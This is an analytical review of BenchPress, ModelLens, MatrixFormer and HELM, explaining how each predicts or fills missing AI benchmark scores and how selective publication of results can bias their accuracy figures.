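First, BenchPress replaces each percentage score s with its logit, ln(s / (100 − s)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger change (0.75) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41). This suits benchmarks where the last few points are the hardest to gain. Scores that aren't percentages, such as programming contest ratings, stay as they are.

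Second, it standardizes the scores on each benchmark by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means the model scored one standard deviation above the average of all models with a score on that benchmark.

Third, it predicts the standardized score of model m on benchmark b as

x̂ = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

Here x̄ is the average of all known scores, x̄_m is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's average. The second term is the model's offset, or how much better it is than average, and the third is the benchmark's offset. The last term corrects for models being better at some things than others. It uses two numbers for each model, u₁ and u₂, and two for each benchmark, v₁ and v₂, so the corrections form a rank-2 matrix.

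The software looks for the u's and v's that best fit the known scores, with a penalty on large values to keep a few results from having too much influence. It solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and keeps alternating. It repeats this process from ten random starting points and averages the results.

Fourth, it reverses the first two steps to get back to an ordinary score.

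Suppose that a model has scores on tests A and B, and we want to predict test C:

| Test | Model's score | Logit | Average logit of all models | Standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| B | 50 | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| C | | | 0.41 | 0.90 | |

The model's average is 0.50. Standardizing set every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and the benchmark offset are also zero, and the prediction before any correction is 0.50. On test C, that gives a logit of 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.86, or a score of about 70. If the software has found u = (0.5, −0.4) for the model and v = (0.4, −0.25) for test C, the correction is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. This raises the standardized prediction to 0.80, the logit to 1.13 and the score to about 76.

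The researchers tried different numbers of corrections and got the lowest error on hidden scores with two. This fits earlier findings that a few factors, or even one general factor, explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. They also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variance in blocks of the table with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence. The block with 13 benchmarks had only six models, all among the most widely tested, and two factors will explain a large share of the variance in almost any data with so few models.

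### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, the researchers hid half of each model's scores, predicted them from everything else, and repeated this with different random choices. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing the benchmark's average. The researchers also tested two adaptations of Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which need a nearly complete set of scores. The better one had a median error of 5.9 points on this table.

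GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, with a median error of 4.7, when it was given the scores of five similar models without model or benchmark names. With the names included, its median error fell to 3.5. It may have used the models' reputations or some published scores it had memorized, which would help much less with a model nobody has written about.

The typical error is a poor guide to how large the errors can get. The 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70 has an interval of roughly 56 to 84. That is precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank the leaders on the many benchmarks where they are less than a point apart.

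BenchPress ranks models more accurately when their scores are further apart. Among all pairs of models with different scores on a benchmark, it put 83.8% in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Among pairs at least five points apart, it got 92.1% right. It was less reliable at identifying the top models, and on the median benchmark it found 72.4% of those that belonged in the top tenth.

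The researchers also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. They added benchmarks one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the error most, and arrived at GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With these, the median error was 3.93 points. Replacing Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with a coding test, MATH-500 and AIME 2026 made the set cheaper, with a median error of 4.55 points.

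Both figures make the results look somewhat better than they are. The researchers used the same scores to pick the five benchmarks and to measure the error, and they say the result doesn't show how well the set would do elsewhere. They also counted the scores on the five benchmarks, which could be as many as 420 of the 2,604, as predictions with zero error. If there were 420, then 3.93 would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict, and the median of those errors would be higher.

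### Predicting a model on its release day

To test whether BenchPress can predict the scores of a new model, the researchers took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on older models, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the rest. The median error across the 27 models fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

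The last figure is misleading, because the revealed scores again counted as perfect predictions. A selection of the models shows the effect:

| Model | Published scores | Median error, 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

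With ten scores revealed, Grok 3 Beta has ten errors of zero, from the revealed scores, and 11 from actual predictions. The median of these 21 errors is the 11th smallest, which is the smallest error among the actual predictions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have so many scores that ten zeros affect the median much less, and their results suggest a typical error of four to six points. That is about half the error with one known score, and still useful to someone deciding whether an expensive test is worth running. But going from five known scores to ten reduces the error less than the headline figures imply.

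The researchers required each of the 27 models to have more than 20 published scores, so that enough would be left to check. The test therefore covers new models that many people were eager to evaluate.

### Which predictions are worse

Errors vary about fortyfold between models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, usually by removing information from the table and checking whether the errors grew. Eight factors had a clear effect on both error measures, even after a correction for the number of tests.

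BenchPress predicted a benchmark's scores less accurately when few models had scores on it, when no other benchmark had closely correlated scores, and when the scores were widely spread. It predicted a model's scores less accurately when the model had few known scores, when no other model had a similar profile, and when the table held only much older models. Its errors were also larger for low-scoring models and for models that don't reason step by step before answering.

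Hiding a developer's other models made no clear difference to BenchPress's predictions, though the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold on one of the two measures. Hiding all the other benchmarks on the same subject also made no clear difference. BenchPress relies on similar patterns of scores, regardless of developer or subject.

In another experiment, the researchers varied only how many scores they gave BenchPress on each of 23 well-covered benchmarks. With 20 scores, the median error was 4.7 points and the 80% interval was 23 points wide. With five, the median error was 5.8 points and the interval was 32 points wide.

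Most of these factors apply where scores are missing. A small developer's model is likely to have few known scores and no close counterpart among OpenAI's and Google's models. A benchmark in a less common language will have few scores, and perhaps no other benchmark is similar to it. BenchPress is therefore likely to be least accurate for the models and benchmarks with the most missing scores.

### Scores that nobody published

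The strongest objection to BenchPress's error figures is that they all come from published scores. BenchPress also fills the final table's 8,568 empty cells, but nobody can say how accurate those predictions are because there are no scores to compare them with. A few of the predictions are meaningless. For example, DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, but the formula would still give it a score on MMMU, whose questions include images.

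Unpublished scores may belong to less popular models and benchmarks than published ones, and in some cases the developer may have seen the score and decided not to release it.

The researchers can partly address the first difference with a small neural network they trained to estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Its inputs are how much several prediction methods disagree, how many scores the model and benchmark have, and how closely each resembles other models or benchmarks. It worked well on hidden published scores, where the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error had a median actual error of 1.8 points. A user could run it on an empty cell and then run the benchmark itself if the estimated error was high.

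But the network also learned from published scores. If scores are missing at random, so that an unpublished score is no different from a published one with the same record, its warnings should be reasonably reliable for empty cells similar to those it was trained on. They can't account for a developer that withholds bad results. In the example above, suppose the model's true average across all tests is 0.30 rather than 0.50, because its developer kept several weak results private. With the same correction, BenchPress should have predicted about 72 on test C instead of 76. It will make this kind of error on every empty cell in the model's row. Hiding some of the published scores and predicting them would not reveal the error, because the published scores do average 0.50.

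The error can also go the other way. Many of the missing MMLU scores would be high, because leading developers dropped the test once it became too easy. Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction works for the whole table.

The researchers also applied the same filters to scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboards and from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of evaluation results, and ran BenchPress on them. The results give some idea of how much the choice of what to publish matters.

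| Table | Models | Benchmarks | Fill rate | Median error, BenchPress | Median error, guessing the benchmark's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 83 | 207 | 57% | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 | 498 | 7.7% | 2.89 | 7.00 |

HELM is the more informative of the two because its own staff run the tests, so a developer can't see a result and then withhold it. BenchPress beat the simple guess there too, so its accuracy doesn't depend on developers' selective reporting. The improvement was only 30%, compared with 59% on Every Eval Ever, but scores on HELM's benchmarks vary less. The Every Eval Ever result shows that BenchPress also works on a much emptier table. In both cases, however, the hidden scores were again ones that someone had chosen to produce, for models and tests that passed the filter.

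*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a third check. It introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills gaps in any table of numbers after training only on artificial tables. The researchers used an early version of BenchPress's data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and three other tables of scores, but did not test BenchPress's algorithm.

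Their test was harder in one respect. They set aside whole models, revealed each one's scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks, and predicted its other published scores. They could reveal only scores that had been published, so some models had very few known scores and a few perhaps none. The comparison method was a simple statistical formula based on the correlations between benchmarks. The table gives the errors with 15 chosen benchmarks, measured in standard deviations of the scores on each benchmark.

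| Table | Fill rate | MatrixFormer | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early BenchPress data | 33.8% | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Scores merged from nine collections | 31.1% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Tests of text-embedding models | 77.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, by subject | 100% | 0.29 | 0.27 |

On the BenchPress data, the simple formula did about as well as guessing the average for each benchmark, and MatrixFormer's error was only 23% lower. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses much more weight than a median does, so they can't be compared with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points. But they show that many predictions can be bad even when the median error is low.

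In the MMLU table, all 5,452 models have a score in all 57 subjects, so nobody chose which subjects to publish for which model. Both methods predicted these scores well, which is encouraging for the general idea. But MMLU's subjects are all multiple-choice exams, far more alike than a software test and a science quiz, and the table has 65 times as many models as the early BenchPress table. Smola, who prepared the data that Saha and colleagues used, calls the early BenchPress table "estimation-limited" in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), because too few models share scores to estimate the correlations well.

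Saha and colleagues note that predictions can't be checked for cells with no published score, so their test has the same limitation as the others. To get around this, someone would have to pick empty cells at random, run those benchmarks and compare the results with the predictions. That would cost money, and some models are no longer available, but even a hundred cells would be better evidence about the gaps than another 20,000 predictions of known scores. A cheaper check would compare BenchPress's predictions from May 2026 with the scores that had appeared in the same cells by August. Those scores would still be ones that somebody wanted to publish, but BenchPress would at least have predicted them before they were in its data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead repeated their usual hidden-score test on the August table, where the median error was 4.4 points.

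### Would running only five tests narrow evaluation?

BenchPress gives developers and users a reason to run fewer benchmarks. If many of them settled on the same five benchmarks, the public record would become even more concentrated. All the benchmark sets the researchers found lean toward reasoning and mathematics, which already dominate developers' announcements.

A method that chooses benchmarks for their ability to predict others tends to leave out unusual ones. Smola compared seven ways of choosing benchmarks on 11 tables, and those that selected good predictors of the rest did best wherever there was enough data. Smola gives the example of three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a benchmark that averages those two, and an outlier unrelated to any of them. The best methods pick a chemistry test and then the average, and they leave out the outlier because it doesn't help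 predict the others. That makes sense if the aim is to reconstruct a table, but the outlier's scores can't be predicted from the other tests.

In the BenchPress data, a safety suite was the hardest benchmark to predict from other tests. Its closest match was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a correlation of only 0.62. A developer that ran only the five recommended benchmarks would therefore lose information about safety in particular, where comparable scores are already scarce.

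The researchers found a much closer match for most other benchmarks. Of the 132 they could compare, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85 with some other benchmark. Some of these matches are due to chance, because the researchers required only five models in common to calculate a correlation. With five models, two unrelated tests will have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so a benchmark compared with 50 others would have three or four such matches by chance. As a warning, the researchers point out that scores on GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, correlate at 0.99, but only across five leading models. They don't believe the two measure the same thing.

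People who use BenchPress to save money also depend on others to keep paying for full evaluations. BenchPress can infer a SWE-bench score from a GPQA score only because many models have been scored on both. If everyone stopped running SWE-bench, BenchPress would have to estimate the relationship from increasingly old models, which made predictions worse in the researchers' own tests. A developer could also train its model to do well on the five tests everyone runs, and BenchPress would then raise its predictions for the other 128 benchmarks whether or not the model had improved on them.

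Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their five benchmarks as suited to one snapshot of the data, to be chosen again whenever the table changes. They don't recommend abandoning the others, and they say a benchmark can be useful even when its score can be inferred. Running it can reveal where a model fails, whether the model has seen the questions before and how it handles new kinds of data, and the results influence what developers try to improve.

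BenchPress could even broaden evaluation if teams used its risk estimates. A team with money for ten benchmarks could use BenchPress to predict scores on the familiar ones and spend the budget on those where it estimates a high risk of error. This would add scores where the table has the fewest, but only if the team published them. A team that just wants a quick scorecard also has little reason to choose the least predictable benchmarks.

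## ModelLens, a system that recommends models from leaderboard records

*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends models for a new dataset, even if no model has a score on it yet, whereas BenchPress needs a few of a model's scores before it can predict the others. The user describes the dataset and the task, names a metric, and gets a ranked list of models without running any of them. Cai, Mo and colleagues trained the system entirely on published scores, so its recommendations depend on which scores people chose to publish.

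### 1.6 million scores for 456 million pairs

Each record in the training data lists a model, a dataset, a task, a metric and a score. Most other sources call a dataset with its metric a benchmark. The records come from three places.

| Source | Records | Models | Datasets | Records per model | Share of model-dataset pairs covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model pages | 1.64 million, with duplicates | | | | |
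| Open LLM Leaderboard | 147,000 | 3,495 | 43 | 42 | 98% |
| Papers with Code | 10,800 | 5,443 | 2,070 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Combined, without duplicates | 1,623,284 | 47,062 | 9,682 | 34 | 0.36% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For example, 47,062 models and 9,682 datasets make about 456 million possible pairs, and 1.62 million records is 0.36% of that. These percentages are upper bounds on coverage because a pair can have several records. If a speech model's page gives both its word error rate and its character error rate on one dataset, that makes two records for one pair. If pairs had two records on average, the combined coverage would be 0.18%.

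The percentage also depends on what counts as a separate dataset. According to the *ModelLens* model card, the public version was trained on a later collection of 1.81 million records, covering 47,242 models and about 86,000 datasets, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.04%. The number of models hardly changed, so the ninefold rise in datasets probably comes from a different way of merging dataset names.

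Neither collection includes models that have no scores. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Even if all 47,062 models in the ModelLens data were on Hugging Face, they would make up only 1.8% of that total.

About nine tenths of the raw records come from Hugging Face pages, where developers describe their own models. The software looked for scores in results files, a standard block of metadata, and tables within the descriptions, using a language model to convert the tables into records. Most of the scores are therefore probably first-party, though the tables often include rival models for comparison. Readers can rarely check such scores against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes another large collection, in which 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one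 party.

Well-known model families have more records per model. For a later test, Cai and colleagues set aside 13 families of language models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. These families have 4,943 models and 364,517 records, or about 74 records per model, compared with 30 for models outside these families. The Open LLM Leaderboard probably accounts for part of the difference, because it produced about 42 records for every model it tested.

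### How ModelLens scores a model

ModelLens represents models and datasets as lists of numbers, which it gets from several kinds of information.

| Information | How ModelLens uses it | Available for a new model or dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model or dataset | Learns numbers specific to it from its past scores | No |
| Model name | Splits it into pieces and learns numbers for each | Yes |
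| Descriptions of the model and dataset | Converts the text with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers | Yes, if someone wrote one |
| Model size | Places it in one of 21 brackets | Yes, if known |
| Model family | Assigns one of 348 labels | Only if the family is in the data |
| Task and metric | Learns numbers for each | Yes, if they are in the data |

From these it calculates a score with two parts:

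score(m, d) = prior(size of m, family of m) + interaction(m, d)

The prior is a small neural network that uses only the model's size bracket and family label. It gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the same value whether the dataset is about chemistry or poetry. The interaction term is a larger network that combines information about the model and the dataset, so it can learn, for example, that a certain family does better at chemistry than its prior predicts.

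Like BenchPress, ModelLens standardizes each score against the other scores on the same dataset and metric, so a model's standardized score depends on which other models have published scores. Suppose a model scores 80. If the published scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, its standardized score is +2. If the developers of weak models publish nothing and the remaining scores average 82 with the same standard deviation, its standardized score is −0.4.

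The network then learns from three losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The pairwise loss takes two models with scores on the same dataset and is

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋))))

where s₊ is ModelLens's score for the better model and s₋ its score for the worse one. If the better model is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

The listwise loss depends on the whole ranking. It is based on the probability of drawing the models in the correct order, one at a time, when each remaining model's chance is proportional to e^s. (The actual formula first divides s by a constant.) If the best, second-best and worst of three models have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of drawing the best first is 67% and the chance of then drawing the second-best is 73%, so the chance of the correct order is 49%. Training adjusts the scores to make the correct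 order more likely. The third loss penalizes errors in predicting the standardized scores themselves and has the least weight.

A network trained this way could rely too heavily on identities, which are useless for a new model. Cai and colleagues therefore replace each identity with a placeholder 10% of the time during training, so the network has to use the name, description, size and family instead. A new model gets the same placeholder, so ModelLens can score it without retraining.

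A family's past scores affect a recommendation mainly through the family label, which goes into both the prior and the interaction term. A new Qwen model benefits from what the network learned from thousands of scores for earlier Qwen models, and the word "Qwen" in its name also links it to them. For a new model from an unknown developer, the network has little more than the model's size and description to use. Many records alone don't raise a family's prior, because the prior also reflects how well the family did against others. But if a family's developers publish mostly their good results, the network will learn too high a prior and apply it to the family's next model.

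In the *ModelLens* code repository, the researchers write that the network recovers family structure from the scores and that this structure is "not supplied as a label". That is misleading, because the network takes the family label as an input.

### Rankings for new datasets and new models

Cai and colleagues used weighted Kendall's tau to measure how well ModelLens's rankings agreed with the published scores. This statistic runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, averages about 0 for a random order, and counts errors near the top more heavily. In the unweighted version, a tau of 0.745 means that 87% of pairs of models are in the right order, and 0.402 means 70%.

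| Test | ModelLens | ZAP | Task2Vec | Model size | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores on 2,967 known datasets | 0.868 | 0.763 | 0.417 | −0.021 | −0.035 |
| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 | 0.227 | 0.059 | −0.104 |
| 375 new models | 0.402 | 0.307 | 0.078 | 0.055 | −0.296 |

ZAP is an earlier neural network that predicts performance from features of the model and dataset. Task2Vec finds the most similar known datasets and reuses their rankings. The last two columns rank models by parameter count and by recent downloads from Hugging Face.

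The large lead on new datasets is partly due to the choice of competitors. On a different set of 2,764 new datasets, Cai and colleagues compared ModelLens with recommender-system methods, the kind used to suggest films. ModelLens scored 0.817 and the best of the others scored 0.800. Even plain matrix factorization, which cannot use a description of the new dataset, scored 0.726, presumably by ranking models by how good they are in general. Much of the ranking on a new dataset therefore seems to depend on which models do well everywhere, which a fairly simple method can learn.

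New models are harder to rank. To simulate new releases, Cai and colleagues held out models by release date. ModelLens ranked these models better than the other methods did, but it put the best model first in fewer than 1% of cases.

Its accuracy on the 609 new datasets also varied by type of task.

| Task | Datasets | ModelLens | ZAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 25 | 0.832 | 0.053 |
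| Matching translated sentences | 116 | 0.781 | 0.150 |
| Classification | 148 | 0.779 | 0.407 |
| Question answering | 13 | 0.677 | 0.075 |
| Clustering | 34 | 0.673 | 0.368 |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 13 | 0.625 | 0.342 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 56 | 0.615 | 0.375 |
| Text generation | 84 | 0.602 | 0.099 |
| Retrieval | 71 | 0.578 | 0.337 |
| Labeling words in a text | 9 | 0.560 | −0.331 |
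| Reordering search results | 14 | 0.499 | 0.251 |

These figures average 0.69 when each dataset counts equally, which is lower than the headline result of 0.745. Perfect rankings on the 26 datasets missing from the table would raise the average only to 0.71, so the headline result must use different weights. Elsewhere in the paper, Cai and colleagues describe an average that gives more weight to datasets with fewer candidate models, which may explain the gap.

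The mix of tasks matters more for readers choosing a chatbot. At least half of the new datasets cover tasks that researchers use to test text-embedding models, such as matching translations and retrieval. Only 84 of the 609 involve generating text, and ModelLens did worse than average on those.

Cai and colleagues suggest that ModelLens does best where rankings follow a model's family or size, as in speech recognition, and worst on tasks such as retrieval, where models are more specialized. But elsewhere in the paper they report strong family effects in retrieval and weaker ones in speech. Size might explain the speech result, but they don't test this.

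On eight image datasets, ModelLens had an average tau of 0.369 without running the models on the new data. The best competing method, which did run them, averaged 0.300. Running the models still helps, because ModelLens's average rose to 0.609 when Cai and colleagues also gave it information from test runs.

### Better candidates for a router

A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models. Cai and colleagues took five routers that chose from the same six models and replaced those models with ModelLens's picks. They limited the picks to models available from the hosting company Together AI and roughly matched them on the number of parameters active for each word. They measured the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over five sets of factual questions.

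| Router | Original models | ModelLens's picks | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNNRouter | 22.7% | 41.1% | 81% |
| MLPRouter | 22.1% | 36.6% | 66% |
| GraphRouter | 26.3% | 39.7% | 51% |
| Router-R1 | 35.5% | 48.2% | 36% |
| RouterDC | 27.8% | 33.8% | 22% |

Most of this gain may come from using newer models. The original six included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B, all from 2024 or earlier. For one of the question sets, Cai and colleagues also tried replacing each model with the newest one of similar size from its own family, if there was one. This raised Router-R1's score from 38.8% to 50.8%, while ModelLens's picks raised it to 52.4%, so the simpler rule achieved 88% of the improvement. ModelLens's picks did have fewer active parameters in total (about 126 billion compared with 161 billion), which makes them cheaper to run.

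Matching on active parameters also understates how large some of the new models are. One pick, Llama 4 Maverick, replaced a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token but has about 400 billion in total. A model with more parameters can store more facts, which helps on factual questions.

### Why downloads ranked models worse than chance

Many people choose the model with the most downloads, so the negative values in the last column of the results are striking. The value for known datasets, −0.035, is close to what a random order would get. On new models it was −0.296, which in the unweighted version would mean that the more popular model scored lower in about 65% of pairs. (The most-downloaded model was still a better first choice than the largest model in all three tests.)

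Selective publication could produce this result even if people do download better models. Suppose popular models average 75 on a dataset and obscure ones average 60. Popular models all have public scores because researchers use them as baselines, but the makers of obscure models publish only scores above 80. Every obscure model in the table then scores above 80, while most popular models score lower. Ranking the published models by downloads would put them in roughly the wrong order, even though downloads would be a good guide to the full set of models.

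Two studies avoid this problem because the researchers ran the models themselves. In the tests by Kahana and colleagues, the best popular model ranked between 30th of 650 and 62nd of 280, depending on the group, while a random pick ranked near the middle. *Model Hubs and Beyond* reports a weak positive correlation between downloads and performance among the 500 most-downloaded sentiment models. It was between 0.20 and 0.27 on every set of texts but one, where it was too small to be statistically significant. After the researchers trained all the models further on the same data, the correlation became slightly negative on easier texts but stayed positive on hard ones.

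Downloads were therefore a somewhat useful guide when researchers tested every model in a sample, and a bad one when they relied on published scores. Selective publication would cause this difference, but the comparison doesn't prove that it did, because the studies used different models and tasks, and there are other possible causes.

People download base models to build on them. A version fine-tuned for a dataset will usually beat its base model on that dataset, and its page is likely to include the result. This can happen without anyone hiding a bad score.

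Download counts also reflect more than people's opinions of a model. Wu and colleagues, who studied Hugging Face, note that the counts include automatic downloads by software, so an old model can stay popular because existing programs depend on it. They also trained a classifier to tell the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models from the bottom 80%, using features such as the length of a model's description and its number of files, but no test scores. Given one model from each group, it would rate the popular one higher 86% of the time. Developers may write more about a model once it is popular, so this result doesn't show that long descriptions attract users.

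Size is unlikely to explain much here. Small models could be popular because they run on cheap hardware, but ranking models by size gave a tau close to zero in all three tests. Larger models therefore had almost no advantage, so a ranking by downloads would lose little accuracy by favoring small ones.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running a random sample of unscored models on some of the ModelLens datasets and recalculating tau. If selective publication is the main cause, the negative relationship should shrink or disappear.

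### Withholding 13 well-known families

Cai and colleagues also tested whether ModelLens merely memorizes which model families do well. They removed every record for 13 families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, DeepSeek, Yi, Falcon, Granite, Aya, OLMo, Zephyr and SOLAR), trained the system on the rest, and had it rank the withheld models. The test had 19,850 rankings, one for each combination of dataset and metric. They compared the results with those of the standard version, which they had trained on all the families.

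| Measure | Trained on all families | Trained without the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top ten (NDCG@10) | 0.761 | 0.723 |
| Quality of the top 30 (NDCG@30) | 0.849 | 0.748 |
| Best model is in the top ten | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Weighted Kendall's tau, full ranking | 0.157 | −0.075 |

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives credit for each good model on a shortlist, more for higher positions, and divides the total by the score of a perfect list. Cai and colleagues conclude from the small drop in NDCG@10 that the system doesn't depend mainly on memorized family results. In their view, it still finds the right group of strong candidates and only makes mistakes in ordering them. They call this the "desirable failure mode" for a recommender, because a user can test the shortlist.

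The results support this reading less than they seem to, because NDCG can be high for a poor ranking. If ten candidates are worth 10 points for the best down to 1 for the worst, a random order gets an NDCG@10 of 0.83 on average, and a reversed one gets 0.67. Cai and colleagues may assign points differently, but their results show the same problem. Ranking new models by downloads gave an NDCG@10 of 0.858 even though tau was −0.296. Without the figure for a random order, readers can't tell whether 0.723 is good.

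Finding the best model in the top ten is also less impressive when the lists are short. The average list in this test had about 18 models, and a random order would put the best model of 18 in the top ten 56% of the time. The tau of −0.075 means that ModelLens did no better than chance over the full ranking.

The averages also hide large differences between families. The table covers the eight withheld families that appear in the most rankings and leaves out a few that appear in fewer than 200.

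| Family | Rankings that include it | NDCG@10, all families | NDCG@10, without the 13 | Tau, all families | Tau, without the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 11,654 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Yi | 8,404 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Mistral | 5,103 | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 3,262 | 0.805 | 0.680 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Gemma | 2,725 | 0.783 | 0.642 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Llama | 2,277 | 0.870 | 0.786 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
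| Phi | 1,501 | 0.870 | 0.799 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 253 | 0.775 | 0.607 | 0.59 | −0.05 |

The overall drop in NDCG@10 is small largely because Granite and Yi appear in so many of the rankings. For the other families in the table, NDCG@10 fell by 0.07 to 0.17. Tau for rankings that include Llama or Qwen models fell from above 0.5 to about 0.1, so ModelLens lost most of its ability to order the models in those rankings without earlier scores from those families.

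Yi appears in almost four times as many rankings as Llama, which is odd because Llama has far more versions. Some of the family labels may be wrong. The labels also don't always reflect which model another was built from. Zephyr counts as its own family, for example, although its best-known model is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Llama derivatives with other names may therefore have stayed in the training data and made the withheld Llama models easier to rank.

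This test measures whether a system trained on less famous families can rank famous ones. Cai and colleagues did not test the reverse, training on the famous families and then recommending obscure models. The reverse is closer to the problem that reporting bias creates, because the famous families have more records per model and users need the most help with models they have never heard of. The researchers could test this by swapping the training and test data, but the test would still cover only obscure models with published scores. The hidden-score tests of BenchPress are also limited to published scores.

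Cai and colleagues acknowledge that public leaderboards "may contain reporting bias toward popular model families and benchmark datasets". They add that recommending models across different media remains difficult where few scores exist, and that optimizing for benchmark performance may encourage narrow evaluation. They don't estimate how much any of this changes ModelLens's recommendations.

### From recommendations to new scores

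ModelLens's recommendations could make the public record more uneven over time. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize clinic notes and has money to test ten. ModelLens suggests ten, mostly Qwen and Llama models, and the hospital tests them and publishes the scores. The next version of ModelLens trains on those scores and gets better at predicting how Qwen and Llama models handle medical text. A small developer's model that wasn't on the list still has no score, so the new version has no new data about it and is no more likely to suggest it.

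This loop is an inference, though Cai and colleagues describe parts of it. They say that ModelLens needs periodic retraining to make full use of new records. They also evaluated three models it had suggested for a test of how well models describe satellite and aerial images, none of which the test's creators had covered, and published the new scores. But they developed the system themselves, and no source measures how other users choose what to test or whether they publish the scores.

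The recommendations Cai and colleagues have published favor well-known developers. Across the five sets of questions in the router experiment, 27 of the 30 picks came from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Mistral or Moonshot. The other three were the same model, Trinity-Mini-Base, from the startup Arcee AI. Their project page lists 12 example recommendations for four tasks, including four Qwen models, three Llama models and two DeepSeek models. These picks may simply be the best models. The router experiment was also limited to models that a commercial host offered, which excluded most obscure models regardless of how ModelLens would rank them.

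Two features of the released version could strengthen the loop. Users can restrict the list to official pretrained models, which would presumably leave out unpopular fine-tunes such as the hidden gems that Kahana and colleagues found. For models outside its training data, ModelLens relies on the similarity of descriptions, which the *ModelLens* model card calls "weaker than the full signal", and it has almost nothing to compare if a model's page is empty.

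ModelLens could also work against the loop. It does not use download counts, and it can rank thousands of models that a person would never consider. A team could reserve two of its ten tests for little-known models that rank fairly high, and publish the results even if they are poor. The released version gives little help in choosing those two models, because its scores only rank models. A user can't tell whether a model ranks low because similar models did badly or because ModelLens has little information about it.

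## HELM and Every Eval Ever, two ways of filling the gaps

BenchPress and ModelLens predict the scores missing from the public record. Two other projects add measured scores to it. Stanford's HELM began in 2022 by running the missing tests. Every Eval Ever, which started in 2026, collects scattered results that others have already produced.

### HELM's first round of tests

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM. Before running their own tests, the researchers counted existing results for 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a given subject area and language, such as summarizing English news articles. The average model had results on 17.9% of them. This count was generous because it included results from later papers and from any test conditions. Several scenarios had no results for any model. The papers that introduced Google's T5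 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common.

The team then ran 30 models on the core scenarios and on 26 narrower ones. This raised coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%. Every model got the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. Liang and colleagues found that prompting details could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%, so scores from different papers were often not comparable even where they existed. But a common prompt doesn't suit every model. T0++, for example, was designed to answer without worked examples.

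The last 4% was missing for technical reasons. Five models, for example, didn't supply the probabilities that some scenarios need for scoring. Gaps like these don't depend on how well a model would have done.

The HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs and 12.2 billion tokens. API fees came to $38,001, and the ten open models used about 19,500 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). The fees listed for individual models add up to $43,230, because $1,743 is listed for each of four Cohere models but included only once in the total. The companies behind the APIs gave Stanford credits, and the owners of the closed models covered their own costs, so the university depended on the goodwill of the developers it was testing.

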